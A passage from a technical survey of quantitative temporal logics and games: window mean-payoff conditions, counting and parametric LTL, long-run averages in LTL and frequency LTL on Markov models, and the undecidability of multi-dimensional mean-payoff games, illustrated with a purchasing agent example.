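"Best" means the maximum if the agent moves in s and the minimum if the environment does. The 0 covers the case in which the total is highest right after this move. The agent can close a window that opens in s exactly when B_ℓ(s) ≥ 0. (The published algorithm instead looks for a single number of steps that works against every reply, which can overlook states where the closing time depends on the environment's choice.)

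The algorithm deletes all states where B_ℓ(s) is negative, along with those from which the environment can force a visit to them. It then repeats the calculation on the smaller graph until nothing is left to delete. From the states that remain, the agent can close every window in time. The agent also wins from any state where it can force the play into this region. The algorithm repeats this whole process on the rest of the graph to find any other winning states.

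The agent needs to watch only one window at a time. Suppose a window opens at step i and closes at step j. At each step m in between, the total since i is still negative, so the total from m to j must be positive. The window that opened at m has therefore also closed by step j.

With one weight, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in ℓ. If ℓ is not given and any bound will do, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that if any window length works in a game with |S| states and weights of at most W in absolute value, a window of (|S| − 1)·(|S|·W + 1) steps is enough. For 3 states and weights up to 3, this is 20 steps.

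The games are much harder with several weights. For a fixed ℓ they are EXPTIME-complete, even with two weights. If ℓ is not given, no primitive recursive algorithm exists, so the running time must outgrow every fixed tower of exponentials. Fixed windows are still easier than totals over the whole run, for which Chatterjee and colleagues proved games with five weights undecidable.

Games also remain decidable when their objectives combine fixed-window conditions on different weights with "and" and "or". Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin (2015) found in *On the complexity of heterogeneous multidimensional quantitative games* that these games are still EXPTIME-complete. Games with the same combinations of long-run averages are undecidable.

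An agent may also need a guarantee for the worst case and a better result under normal conditions. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) requires the windows to reach one average whatever the environment does, and another with probability 1 if the environment follows known probabilities. Requiring both guarantees does not raise the problem's complexity class above that of either one alone, though the agent's strategy may need more memory. The combined problem can be solved in polynomial time for a fixed window length ℓ (written in unary) and is in NP ∩ coNP if ℓ is not given.

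### Counting events before a goal

A stretch can also end when a certain event happens. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, added counts to the "until" operator. One of their formulas is

G(request₁ → F[#access₂ ≤ 5] access₁).

It means that whenever process 1 requests access to a critical section, it gets in before process 2 has entered more than five times.

Counts never decrease, so a checker can count down from the constant. After process 2 enters once, the condition becomes #access₂ ≤ 4, after the second entry it becomes #access₂ ≤ 3, and so on. Every formula of the logic therefore has an equivalent in plain LTL, but the equivalent can be very long. For example, "a occurs k times with no b in between" requires at least k − 1 nested temporal operators in LTL, while the number k takes only a few digits to write.

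Satisfiability and model checking are EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder than for plain LTL. Baier and colleagues avoid this increase for their windows because they count an automaton's states when measuring the length of a formula. A window of 1000 steps therefore adds about 1000 to the length, instead of the four digits needed to write the number.

The complexity drops to PSPACE if each constraint contains only upper limits or only lower limits. Suppose process 1 has made three requests, and process 2 may still enter 5, 3 and 2 times before reaching the limit for each. If process 1 enters before the strictest limit runs out, all three limits are met, so the checker needs only one countdown. If the constraint required exact counts, the checker would have to keep all three.

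Subtracting one count from another makes the logic undecidable, because the number of increases minus the number of decreases can serve as a counter. As in the proof for LTL with running totals, Laroussinie and colleagues use a formula that every run with a wrong move satisfies, so only the correct run has to halt to satisfy it.

### Asking only for some bound

Sometimes a user has no particular limit in mind and only wants to rule out costs that grow without end. Zimmermann (2015), in *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs*, studied formulas with a variable in place of the limit, such as

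G(ordered → F≤x confirmed).

A system satisfies this formula if there is a value of x such that, on every run, each order is confirmed at a cost of at most x. Costs are non-negative whole numbers.

The variable matters most when a requirement includes an assumption about the environment. Suppose the agent pays a fee for each step it waits, and the merchant confirms orders infinitely often but takes longer each time. The merchant eventually confirms every order, so the ordinary LTL requirement holds. But the fees per order grow without bound, so no value of x is large enough for all of them.

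To check such formulas, Zimmermann adapted a method that divides a run into blocks of alternating colours. The method replaces "confirmed at a cost of at most x" with "confirmed before the colour changes twice", which plain LTL can express. If every block costs more than x, any confirmation within cost x comes before the second change. Conversely, if every block costs at most k, any confirmation before the second change comes within cost 2k.

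The checker then looks for a coloured run that violates the new formula and in which every block contains a loop with positive cost. Repeating these loops raises the cost of each block above any given bound, so the system violates the original formula for every x. If no such run exists, the system satisfies the original formula for some x.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete and solving games is 2EXPTIME-complete, as for plain LTL. Both results also hold with several kinds of cost, each with its own limits. If a suitable x exists for model checking, there is one that is at most exponential in the length of the formula and linear in the number of states and the largest cost. Finding the smallest suitable x also takes only polynomial space.

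The logic has one important restriction: the same variable may not limit both an "eventually" and an "always". A larger x makes F≤x easier to satisfy and G≤x harder, so together they can force an exact distance. If every step costs 1, for example,

G≤x(not p) and F≤x(X p)

means that p next occurs after exactly x + 1 steps. With exact distances, a formula could require a run to write out the successive tape contents of a Turing machine, each in a row of x + 1 cells, and to compare every cell with the same place in the next row. A machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so some x would be large enough exactly when the machine halts.

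## Long-run averages in LTL

LTL remains decidable if the only numbers in its formulas are long-run averages of a whole run. Boker and colleagues proved this for the assertions LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c and LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c, which compare the lim inf or the lim sup of the running average of v with a constant c. In one of their examples, a system counts as happy if every wish eventually comes true, or if its long-run income and pleasure are both positive:

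G(wish → F fulfilled) or (LimInfAvg(income) > 0 and LimInfAvg(pleasure) > 0).

Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete, as for plain LTL.

### Taking the averages out of the formula

A long-run average does not depend on how a run begins, so no finite stretch of harm, however severe, changes it. The average is also the same whichever step of the run it is computed from, so an assertion θ about it is either true at every step or false at every step. The formulas X θ, F θ and G θ are therefore all equivalent to θ.

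This makes it possible to simplify larger formulas too. Take (p or A) U (q or B), where A and B are assertions about long-run averages and p and q are labels:

- If B is true, the formula holds immediately.
- If B is false and A is true, only F q remains.
- If both are false, p U q remains.

The formula is therefore equivalent to B or (A and F q) or (p U q), which has no average inside a temporal operator. In general, a formula with k such assertions splits into 2^k cases, one for each way of making them true or false. Each case consists of a plain LTL formula and a list of conditions on the averages.

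The reduction from two-counter machines doesn't work for this logic because it needs a formula that detects a single wrong move at a zero test, and a single move doesn't change any long-run average.

### The procedure, step by step

The purchasing agent spends most when it alternates between idle and buy, for a long-run average of 3/2. Since refunds bring money back, one might expect an agent that keeps issuing them to spend less than this:

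GF refund → LimSupAvg(spend) < 3/2.

To check this requirement, the procedure looks for a run that violates it.

1. **Split the negation into cases.** The negation is "GF refund, and not LimSupAvg(spend) < 3/2". If the assertion about spending is true, the negation is false. The only case left to check is GF refund together with LimSupAvg(spend) ≥ 3/2.
2. **Turn the LTL part into a Büchi automaton.** This is a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if some path through the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. For GF refund, two states are enough. The automaton moves to "seen" whenever it reads refund and to "waiting" whenever it reads anything else, and "seen" is accepting.
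3. **Take the product with the system.** Each state of the product combines a state of the agent with the state of the automaton after reading it. Here the product has three reachable states: idle/waiting, buy/waiting and refund/seen.
4. **Find the strongly connected components.** A strongly connected component is a largest possible set of states in which every state can reach every other. A run that leaves a component can never return, so every run eventually stays in one. Only components with an accepting state matter. In the example, all three states form one component, and refund/seen is accepting.
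5. **Work out which averages the component's cycles can produce.** The cycle between idle and buy has average spending 3/2, which meets the condition.

The procedure reports a violation. The cycle it found contains no refund, and every loop with a refund has an average below 3/2, so the violating run has to combine that cycle with a loop that contains a refund.

### Detours at steps 2, 4, 8, 16

Suppose the agent alternates between idle and buy, but takes a detour near steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it is not in buy at one of these steps, it delays the detour until its next purchase. The detour takes three steps, refund, idle and buy, after which the agent resumes alternating.

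In the first million steps of the original run, the agent spends 1,500,000 units. The 19 detours at steps 2 to 524,288 add 57 steps and 19 units, so the average becomes 1,500,019 / 1,000,057, or about 1.49993. The average still approaches 3/2 even though the agent issues infinitely many refunds, so the requirement fails.

Boker and colleagues prove this for any finite detour. Suppose the detour has length k and no value in the system exceeds c in absolute value. Up to step n of the original run there are at most log₂ n detours, so they change the running average by at most

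2ck · log₂(n) / n,

which tends to 0. The new run has the same lim inf and lim sup as the old one for every variable.

The procedure can treat the two conditions separately because increasingly rare detours don't change a run's averages. If a component contains both an accepting state and a run with the right averages, adding such detours to the accepting state makes the run satisfy the LTL part too.

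The lemma also implies that a long-run error rate of 0 allows infinitely many errors, provided they become rare enough. Someone who wants errors to eventually stop needs a stronger requirement, FG(not error), which plain LTL can express.

### The triangle of possible averages

With several variables, step 5 has to determine which combinations of averages are possible. A simple cycle is one that visits no state twice, and the agent has three of them:

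| Cycle | Average spending | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 |
| idle, buy | 3/2 | 0 |
| idle, buy, refund | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Any closed path breaks up into simple cycles, and its averages are the mean of the cycles' averages, weighted by each cycle's share of the steps. Conversely, a run can produce any weighted mean of these averages by repeating the cycles in the right proportions. If two cycles have no state in common, the run has to travel between them, but it can repeat each cycle more and more times before moving on, so that the share of steps spent travelling tends to 0.

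The possible averages therefore form the convex hull of the points for the simple cycles, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For the agent, this is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3), where the first coordinate is spending and the second is the error rate. Spending equals the error rate on the side from (0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3) and is higher everywhere else in the triangle.

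Is there a run with average spending of at most 1/2 and an error rate of at least 1/4? The top corner meets both conditions, so the agent only has to repeat idle, buy, refund. Other limits give different answers:

| Average spending | Error rate | Point in the triangle | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1/2 | at least 1/4 | (1/3, 1/3) | every purchase leads to a refund |
| at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | (5/8, 1/4) | two of every three purchases lead to a refund |
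| at most 1/5 | at least 1/4 | none | none with convergent averages |

In the second row, no simple cycle meets both conditions alone, so the run repeats two refunded purchases and one ordinary purchase, which together take 8 steps, cost 5 units and produce 2 errors. The third row is impossible because spending is never lower than the error rate in the triangle.

### Lim inf and lim sup

The third row of the table needs more care because some runs have averages that never converge. Suppose the agent alternates between phases of idling and phases in which every purchase leads to a refund, and the n-th phase lasts n times as long as everything before it. The pair of running averages is close to (0, 0) at the end of each idle phase and close to (1/3, 1/3) at the end of each refund phase. In between, it moves along the left side of the triangle.

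Every point to which the running averages come arbitrarily close again and again is an accumulation point. Alur, Degorre and colleagues (2009), in *On omega-languages defined by mean-payoff conditions*, argue that conditions on long-run averages should examine the whole set of these points. For a single variable v, the lim inf is the lowest accumulation point and the lim sup the highest. This gives:

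- LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c means that v is at least c at every accumulation point.
- LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c means that v is at least c at some accumulation point.
- For upper limits it is the other way round. LimSupAvg(v) ≤ c concerns every accumulation point, and LimInfAvg(v) ≤ c only some.

"Spending of at most 1/5 and an error rate of at least 1/4" can therefore mean four things:

| Spending | Error rate | Is there such a run? |
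|---|---|---|
| lim sup ≤ 1/5 | lim inf ≥ 1/4 | no |
| lim sup ≤ 1/5 | lim sup ≥ 1/4 | no |
| lim inf ≤ 1/5 | lim inf ≥ 1/4 | no |
| lim inf ≤ 1/5 | lim sup ≥ 1/4 | yes |

In the first three rows, at least one condition applies to every accumulation point, so a single point would have to satisfy both, but the triangle contains no such point. In the last row, a different point can satisfy each condition. The run with alternating phases approaches (0, 0), where spending is low, and (1/3, 1/3), where the error rate is high.

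The general test works the same way. For each condition that only some accumulation point must satisfy, the hull must contain a point that satisfies it and all the conditions required of every accumulation point. The run then visits these points in turn, in longer and longer phases. Its averages move in a straight line from one point to the next, and the conditions required of every accumulation point hold along that line if they hold at both ends.

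Negating a condition on every accumulation point gives a condition on at least one. For example, LimSupAvg(spend) ≤ 1/2 requires every accumulation point of the running averages to be at most 1/2, so a single point above 1/2 violates it. The lim sup is therefore the right choice for a strict cap on spending, and the lim inf is the right choice for a guaranteed minimum.

### The cost of checking

In 2011, Boker and colleagues' first version of the procedure listed the simple cycles of the product. A graph can have exponentially many such cycles, so the running time was exponential in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

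The 2014 journal version avoids the list with an algorithm by Yaron Velner. For a system with n states and a formula of length m, the running time is polynomial in n and exponential in m. With nondeterministic choices, the procedure needs memory only logarithmic in n and polynomial in m, because it can go through the cases one at a time and generate the product as needed.

One way to do without the list of cycles is to look for the share of steps that a run spends on each edge. The shares must add up to 1, and each state must have as much coming in as going out. Write i for the share of idle → idle, b for idle → buy, k for buy → idle, r for buy → refund and d for refund → idle. The first question about the triangle becomes

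i + b + k + r + d = 1, b = k + r, r = d, 3b − 2r ≤ 1/2, r ≥ 1/4.

One solution is b = r = d = 1/3 and i = k = 0. These equations resemble those for the EF logic but are easier to solve, because shares can be fractions while edge counts must be whole numbers. The used edges also don't have to be connected, because the run can move between separate cycles in the same component less and less often.

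The procedure also works if the system has its own fairness condition, which it combines with the Büchi condition from the formula. Formulas may also contain regular expressions, because the procedure already turns the LTL part into an automaton.

### How often a whole formula is true

In Boker and colleagues' logic, each average concerns a variable of the system. *A Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Constraints* (Tomita, Hiura and colleagues, 2012) introduced a logic in which an average can also depend on which formulas are true at each step. One can then limit, for example, the share of steps at which "buy → X refund" holds. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) states that model checking and satisfiability are both decidable for this logic.

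The difficulty is that the value at a step can depend on the future. When the agent buys, nobody can yet tell whether a refund will follow. Tomita and colleagues translate formulas into nondeterministic Büchi automata with several averages. These automata guess at each step whether a subformula is true, count the step accordingly, and check the guess later.

This approach doesn't work for systems with random moves. If a refund depends on chance, no guess made at the time of purchase is right on every run. Checking probabilities normally requires a deterministic automaton, and Forejt and Krčál note that deterministic automata with averages cannot express everything in this logic.

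### Systems with fixed probabilities

The choice between lim inf and lim sup is largely irrelevant in a finite Markov chain, where fixed probabilities determine every move. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) recalls that the two agree with probability 1.

Forejt and Krčál study a version of frequency LTL for such systems. It has the ordinary "until" (a frequency "until" leads to undecidability even without probabilities) and a new operator G^p. The formula G^p φ means that the long-run share of steps where φ holds, taken as a lim inf, is at least p.

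Suppose the agent buys with probability 1/2 whenever it is idle, and each purchase leads to a refund with probability 1/2. In the long run it spends 4/7 of its steps in idle, 2/7 in buy and 1/7 in refund. To find how often "buy → X refund" holds, multiply each state's share by the probability that the formula is true there, and add the results:

4/7 · 1 + 2/7 · 1/2 + 1/7 · 1 = 6/7.

So G^p(buy → X refund) has probability 1 if p is at most 6/7, and probability 0 otherwise. The algorithm does this calculation for each part of the system that a run cannot leave, and replaces G^p φ with a plain LTL formula for "the run eventually reaches a part where the share is at least p". It works outward from the innermost G^p until none is left. The running time is polynomial in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same bound Forejt and Krčál give for plain LTL.

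The usual law of large numbers does not justify this calculation, because the truth values of φ at different steps are not independent. For example, if F refund is true at step 100, it is also true at step 50. Forejt and Krčál instead use a version of the law for events whose dependence fades quickly as the steps get further apart.

### Choices and chance together

In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses actions and chance determines their results. Suppose the agent decides whether to buy, but each purchase leads to a refund with probability 1/2. If the agent buys whenever it can, the average purchase takes 2.5 steps including the idle step, costs 2 units and produces half an error. The long-run averages of cost and errors are then (4/5, 1/5). By idling more, the agent can reach any point on the line segment from there to (0, 0), but no other point in the triangle. An error rate of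 1/4 therefore has probability 0.

Forejt and Krčál first solved the problem for formulas in which every share p is 1 and negation applies only to labels. Even G^1 φ differs from G φ, because it allows exceptions whose share of the steps tends to 0. In their example, a network service must go offline for maintenance infinitely often but answer queries with frequency 1. It can do both by starting maintenance on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the waiting state, as with the detours above.

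*Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) gives an algorithm for formulas with any share p, provided that "until" does not occur inside G or G^p. The algorithm finds a suitable strategy in doubly exponential time. One example is a server that receives its role, load balancer or worker, at startup. A load balancer must meet its rule for forwarding and confirming requests in at least 99% of steps. A worker must meet its rule, which is to process requests within two steps, in at least 85% of steps. The whole formula must hold with probability 0.95.

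The restriction on "until" comes from how the automaton calculates the shares. At each step it starts a new token, which tracks whether φ holds from that step on. Without "until", every token finishes after a bounded number of steps, so finitely many states can record how many tokens are at each stage.

"Eventually" causes no trouble because the truth value of F q stops changing at some point. If q happens infinitely often, F q is always true, and otherwise it is false from some point on. One can therefore treat it much like an assertion about a long-run average. By contrast, p U q can switch between true and false forever, and a token waiting for q may have to wait arbitrarily long.

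The rest of the algorithm resembles the procedure for graphs, with end components in place of strongly connected components. An end component is a set of states in which the agent can remain for ever, whatever the random outcomes, and still get from any state to any other. In each end component, the best strategy meets the conditions with probability either 0 or 1, and linear equations for the share of each action determine which. The equations need a separate set of shares for each lower bound on a lim sup, and every set must satisfy all the lower bounds on lim infs. Finally, the algorithm finds the highest probability of reaching an end component where the conditions can be met with probability 1.

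Forejt and colleagues note that, with a small change, the algorithm can handle several long-run averages combined with a Rabin condition, the counterpart of the Büchi condition for deterministic automata. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Rabin automaton, so the modified algorithm can check LTL together with any number of long-run averages.

*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) presents a tool for such combinations. It finds a strategy with the highest long-run average reward among those that satisfy an LTL formula with a given probability and keep the frequency of certain states within limits. It can also handle several rewards at once.

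### How much the agent has to remember

A strategy that acts only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on needs infinite memory, because it has to count ever longer waits. An agent with finite memory can often get close to the same long-run average. Whether that is enough depends on whether the requirement uses > or ≥ to compare the average with its threshold.

Suppose the agent that chooses when to issue a refund must do so infinitely often. If its average spending must also be at least 3/2, the long-run frequency of refunds must be zero. If the average only has to exceed 1.4, the agent can buy whenever it is idle and issue a refund after each purchase with probability 1/20. It then issues infinitely many refunds with probability 1, and its average is about 1.41. This strategy needs no memory. Without randomness, the agent could issue a refund after every 18th purchase, but it would have to count to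 18.

Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, proved that this holds in general for Markov decision processes with one average and a parity condition. Parity conditions constrain which states a run visits infinitely often, and with a suitable automaton they can express any LTL formula. If the average must be greater than 0, there is always an optimal strategy that uses randomness and no memory, while strategies without randomness can need exponentially much memory. If the average only has to be at least 0, the agent can need infinite memory even when nothing happens by chance. (Subtracting a constant from all values turns any other threshold into 0.)

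An agent's designer can therefore avoid the problem by leaving some slack in the threshold. The designer can also use fixed windows, as in the previous section. On the run with rare refunds, each refund opens a window in which the average never gets back to 3/2, so the run fails the windowed condition.

Without a worst-case guarantee, an agent that can meet a window condition with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also meet it with probability exactly 1. Gaba showed that this no longer holds when every run must also reach a minimum average.

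All these algorithms require the probabilities in advance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for learning a strategy by trial and error when the probabilities are unknown. It looks for a strategy with the highest long-run average reward among those most likely to satisfy a temporal requirement. The requirement φ must be equivalent to F φ, so that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. GF buy meets this condition, but G(not error) does not.

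The agent learns during one continuous run, without being reset to the start. Every state must be reachable from every other, because otherwise one early mistake could trap the agent. Combining the environment with an automaton can destroy this property, but Kazemi and colleagues found a construction that preserves it. They also relaxed the condition slightly to cover some environments in which not all states can reach one another. They proved that their method converges, and in their experiments it reliably found optimal strategies, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

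## Games with several long-run averages

If nobody knows how often a merchant will grant refunds, the agent needs a strategy that works whatever the merchant does. Finding such a strategy means solving a game between the agent and its environment. *Extending finite-memory determinacy by Boolean combination of winning conditions* (Le Roux, Pauly and Randour, 2018) describes winning strategies as blueprints for controllers, which are cheaper to build when they need less memory. The game involves several averages when the agent has conflicting aims. In the paper's example, a server that answers faster also uses more energy.

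In a multi-dimensional mean-payoff game, the current state determines whether the agent or the environment chooses the next move. Each move carries several numbers, and the agent wins if their long-run averages meet the requirement. As before, subtracting each threshold from the corresponding numbers lets us compare every average with 0.

In the purchasing game from the first section, where the merchant decides about refunds, the agent must now buy in at least 1/4 of all steps and spend at most 1/2 per step on average. Repeating idle, buy, refund meets both conditions, since the share of purchases and the average spending are both 1/3. But the merchant can refuse all refunds. Average spending is then three times the share of purchases, so an agent that buys often enough spends at least 3/4 per step and loses. With a spending limit of 3/4, the agent wins by buying at every fourth step.

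### Two customers and unlimited memory

An agent can need infinite memory to keep two long-run averages high, even without an opponent. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* shows this with a two-state example. The states can be pictured as two customers, A and B. Each step spent with a customer earns 2 units for that customer, and each switch takes one step that earns nothing. The goal is for both long-run averages to be at least 1.

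An agent with finite memory ends up repeating some cycle. If the cycle includes only one customer, the other gets nothing. If it includes both, at least two of its steps are switches, so the two averages add up to less than 2 and cannot both be 1. An agent that can count without limit does better by switching less and less often:

| Strategy | Lim inf of each average | Lim sup of each average |
|---|---|---|
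| n steps with A, n steps with B, and so on, for a fixed n | n/(n + 1) | n/(n + 1) |
| the same, but n grows by 1 each round | 1 | 1 |
| the n-th phase lasts n times as long as everything before it | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, each average comes close to 2 again and again, but never both at the same time.

Lowering the threshold slightly makes finite memory sufficient for lim inf averages, but not for lim sup averages. If both lim inf averages need only reach 0.9, phases of nine steps are enough. Unlimited memory brings both lim sup averages to 2, while finite memory keeps at least one below 1.

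### Requirements joined by "and"

If all conditions must hold at the same time, an algorithm can determine the winner. The first four rows of this table give results from *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*. Bruyère and colleagues list the result in the last row and the amounts of memory for games with totals.

| Requirement | Complexity | Memory the agent may need |
|---|---|---|
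| every lim sup average is at least 0 | in NP and in coNP | infinite |
| every lim inf average is at least 0 | coNP-complete | infinite |
| lim sup for some weights, lim inf for the others | coNP-complete | infinite |
| no total ever drops below 0, for some initial credit | coNP-complete | exponential |
| no total ever drops below 0, for a given initial credit | 2EXPTIME-complete | doubly exponential |

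For problems in coNP, a program can confirm a "no" answer in polynomial time if it is given a correct guess. Here, "no" means the agent cannot win.

**Lim sup.** If the agent has a separate winning strategy for each average from every state, it can win for all of them at once by alternating between these strategies. Suppose L steps have passed, no weight exceeds W in absolute value, and α is positive. The agent follows its strategy for the first average for at least LW/α steps, and stops once the average over this phase is at least −α. The phase must end, because otherwise the strategy would not be winning. The steps before the phase can lower the overall average by at most another α, so the overall average is now at least −2α. The agent does the same for the other averages, then halves α and starts again.

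To find the winner, the algorithm looks for states from which the environment can win the game played with only one of the averages. It deletes them and repeats the search on the smaller graph until it finds none. With k weights and |S| states, it solves at most about k·|S| games with one average. A polynomial algorithm for games with one average would therefore give a polynomial algorithm for games with any number of lim sup averages.

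**Lim inf.** Taking turns fails here because the other averages may drop while the agent raises one. The environment needs no memory to win these games, so a program can guess one fixed choice for each of the environment's states. This leaves a graph where only the agent chooses. The program then solves linear equations for the share of each edge, as in the previous section, to check whether the agent can still win.

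The hardness proof turns a logical formula, made of clauses such as "x or y" and "not x or y", into a game. In each round, the agent names a clause and the environment picks one of its literals (a variable or its negation). Each literal has a total. Picking a literal adds 1 to its total and subtracts 1 from the total of its negation.

If y is true, both clauses are true, so the environment can always pick y. A round takes three moves, so the average for "not y" is −1/3 and the agent loses. If the clauses "x or not y" and "not x or not y" are added, no assignment makes all four clauses true, so any fixed choices by the environment include a literal in one clause and its negation in another. The agent alternates between those two clauses, which keeps the totals bounded and makes all averages 0. Deciding who wins is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

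### Combining the averages into one

With few weights of limited size, the lim inf games become easier. In the purchasing game with a spending limit of 1/2, two quantities must average at least 0:

a = buy − 1/4 and b = 1/2 − spend.

If the merchant never grants refunds, 3a + b equals −1/4 at every step (−3/4 + 1/2 in idle and 9/4 + 1/2 − 3 in buy). The long-run averages of a and b therefore cannot both be at least 0.

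*Hyperplane Separation Technique for Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Velner, 2012) bases an algorithm on such combinations. Each combination with non-negative factors gives an ordinary game with one average. If the agent can win all of these games from every state, it can win the original game. The running time is polynomial if the number of weights k and the largest weight W are fixed, but the bound for n states contains the factor (k·n·W)^(k² + 2k + 1), whose exponent is 9 for two weights and 16 for three.

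### Totals that must not drop below zero

In a multi-energy game, each total starts with some credit and must never drop below 0.

In the example with two customers, subtracting 0.9 from each account at every step turns a threshold of 0.9 into an energy condition. The account of the customer being served then gains 1.1 per step, the other loses 0.9, and a switch lowers both by 0.9. With phases of nine steps, starting with A, A's account can start at 0 and B's needs a credit of 9. After 20 steps both accounts are back at these values, so the agent can repeat the cycle for ever. With a threshold of 1, staying with one customer only moves units from one account to the other, and every switch lowers both accounts by 1, so no initial credit lasts for ever.

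Finite memory is enough for the agent in these games. On any run where the totals never become negative, the agent eventually returns to a state with every total at least as high as on some earlier visit. It can then act as it did after that visit. The environment needs no memory if the agent may choose the credit. If one credit is enough when the environment always goes left at some state, and another is enough when it always goes right, their sum is enough for any mixture of the two.

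If the credit is given in advance, the agent cannot add credits in this way. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* contains a game in which the agent starts with credits of 2 and 0 and survives if the environment always makes the same choice. The agent loses if the environment first goes right, which leaves the agent with 1 and 1, and then goes left.

An agent with finite memory can keep all averages at or above 0 exactly when some initial credit lets it keep all totals at or above 0, as in an energy game. In both cases, its strategy must not allow a loop that lowers any total. If the agent must play without memory, the problem is NP-complete, even with two weights that take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

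### Adding "or"

Some requirements combine conditions with "and" and "or", such as "customer A's average is at least 1, or both B's and C's are". Velner and Alexander Rabinovich showed in 2011 that games with such requirements are decidable if every condition is a lower bound on a lim inf. These games are also decidable if every condition is a lower bound on a lim sup.

Negation mixes lim inf and lim sup requirements, because if the lim inf of v's average is not at least 0, then the lim sup of the average of −v is greater than 0. Velner (2014) proved in *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable* that no algorithm can determine the winner for all requirements that combine "and", "or", lim inf and lim sup.

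The proof again starts from counter machines, with the agent simulating the machine and the environment checking for errors. One wrong move does not change a long-run average, so the game has to repeat the simulation again and again, and each error must be large enough to affect the average of the whole run. The game has three parts:

- **Simulation.** The agent goes through the program and declares at each zero test whether the counter is zero. If it reaches the halting state, it stays there and loses.
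- **Blame.** The environment can interrupt the simulation if it has noticed an error. It then stays in this part for as long as it likes and changes certain totals.
- **Reset.** After each blame, the players restore the totals to fixed proportions, and the simulation starts again from the beginning.

The agent should be able to win exactly when the machine never halts.

### A counter as a ratio of totals

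Velner first explains the construction for one counter, which takes eight weights. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

| Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ℓ, r | measure how long each simulated command takes |
| g | sets the required length |
| c⁺, c⁻ | store the counter, together with h |
| h | serves as a comparison for c⁺ and c⁻ |
| x, y | prevent the agent from staying in the reset part for ever |

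Suppose the first reset takes 1000 steps and leaves g and h at −1000, r, c⁺ and c⁻ at 1000, and ℓ at 0. Each command should now take 1000 steps, during which the agent moves 1000 units from r to ℓ or back, like sand in an hourglass. The total g stays the same, and h falls by 1 per step. The changes to c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the command:

- To add 1 to the counter, c⁺ rises by 2 per step and c⁻ stays the same.
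- To subtract 1, c⁻ rises by 2 per step and c⁺ stays the same.
- If the counter does not change, both rise by 1 per step.

The counter's value is then (c⁺ − |h|) / |g|:

| Command | r | ℓ | \|h\| | c⁺ | c⁻ | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the reset | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| add 1 | 0 | 1000 | 2000 | 3000 | 1000 | 1 |
| no change | 1000 | 0 | 3000 | 4000 | 2000 | 1 |
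| add 1 | 0 | 1000 | 4000 | 6000 | 2000 | 2 |
| subtract 1 | 1000 | 0 | 5000 | 6000 | 4000 | 1 |

Later resets are much longer because each has to outweigh everything before it. If a later reset leaves g at −1,000,000, each command takes a million steps. A command therefore always fills a substantial share of the run so far, and an error in the hundredth simulation affects the averages about as much as one in the first.

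### Detecting a false zero test

Suppose that after the last row of the table, when the counter is 1, the agent declares it to be zero. The environment then moves to the blame part, where each step lowers c⁻ by 1 and raises h by 1. After 4500 steps there, c⁻ has fallen from 4000 to −500 and h has risen from −5000 to −500. The whole run has taken 9500 steps, so both averages are −500/9500 = −1/19.

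This cannot happen if the counter really is zero, because c⁻ then equals |h|. By the time c⁻ drops below 0, h is above 0.

If the agent instead declares a counter of zero to be positive, it has to subtract 1 next. The counter becomes −1, c⁺ is smaller than |h|, and the environment can use c⁺ in the same way.

The environment checks the length of each command in a similar way. If the agent moves only 700 units to ℓ, 850 steps of blame leave both ℓ and g at −150. If the agent moves more than 1000, r is already negative while g is still −1000, and the environment can go straight to the reset.

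The agent's requirement is

((ℓ and r) or g) and ((c⁺ and c⁻) or h) and x and y.

Here ℓ, r, c⁺ and c⁻ stand for "the lim inf of this average is at least 0", and g, h, x and y for "the lim sup of this average is at least 0".

If the machine halts, the environment wins. An agent that simulates it correctly reaches the halting state, where x falls forever. An agent that makes an error in every simulation gives the environment infinitely many chances to push one of ℓ, r, c⁺ and c⁻ below some fixed negative average. Meanwhile, the matching g or h never gets close to 0, so one of the first two brackets is false.

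If the machine never halts, the agent wins by simulating it correctly, with smaller and smaller rounding errors. When the environment blames the agent and pushes c⁻ below 0, h rises to 0 or above. If this happens infinitely often, the lim sup of h's average is at least 0. If the environment stops blaming the agent, the last simulation continues forever, and c⁺ and c⁻ never fall again.

For a second counter, two more weights are enough, because both counters can share h. Games with ten weights are therefore undecidable.

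### The role of lim inf and lim sup

Roughly, the second bracket means that h must be high whenever c⁺ or c⁻ is low. The lim inf depends on the low points that keep recurring, and the lim sup on the high ones.

If h also used the lim inf, the condition on h would always be false, because every reset brings h's average close to −1. The environment could also make the condition on c⁻ false by blaming the agent for no reason, so the agent would lose even with a correct simulation. If c⁺ and c⁻ used the lim sup, errors would have no consequences, because every reset brings their averages back to about 1. The game would be decidable only if all its conditions used the lim inf, or all of them the lim sup.

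The resets are needed because the environment does not know in advance which counter the agent will misreport. Without them, an error on one counter could cancel the effect that an earlier error on the other had on the averages.

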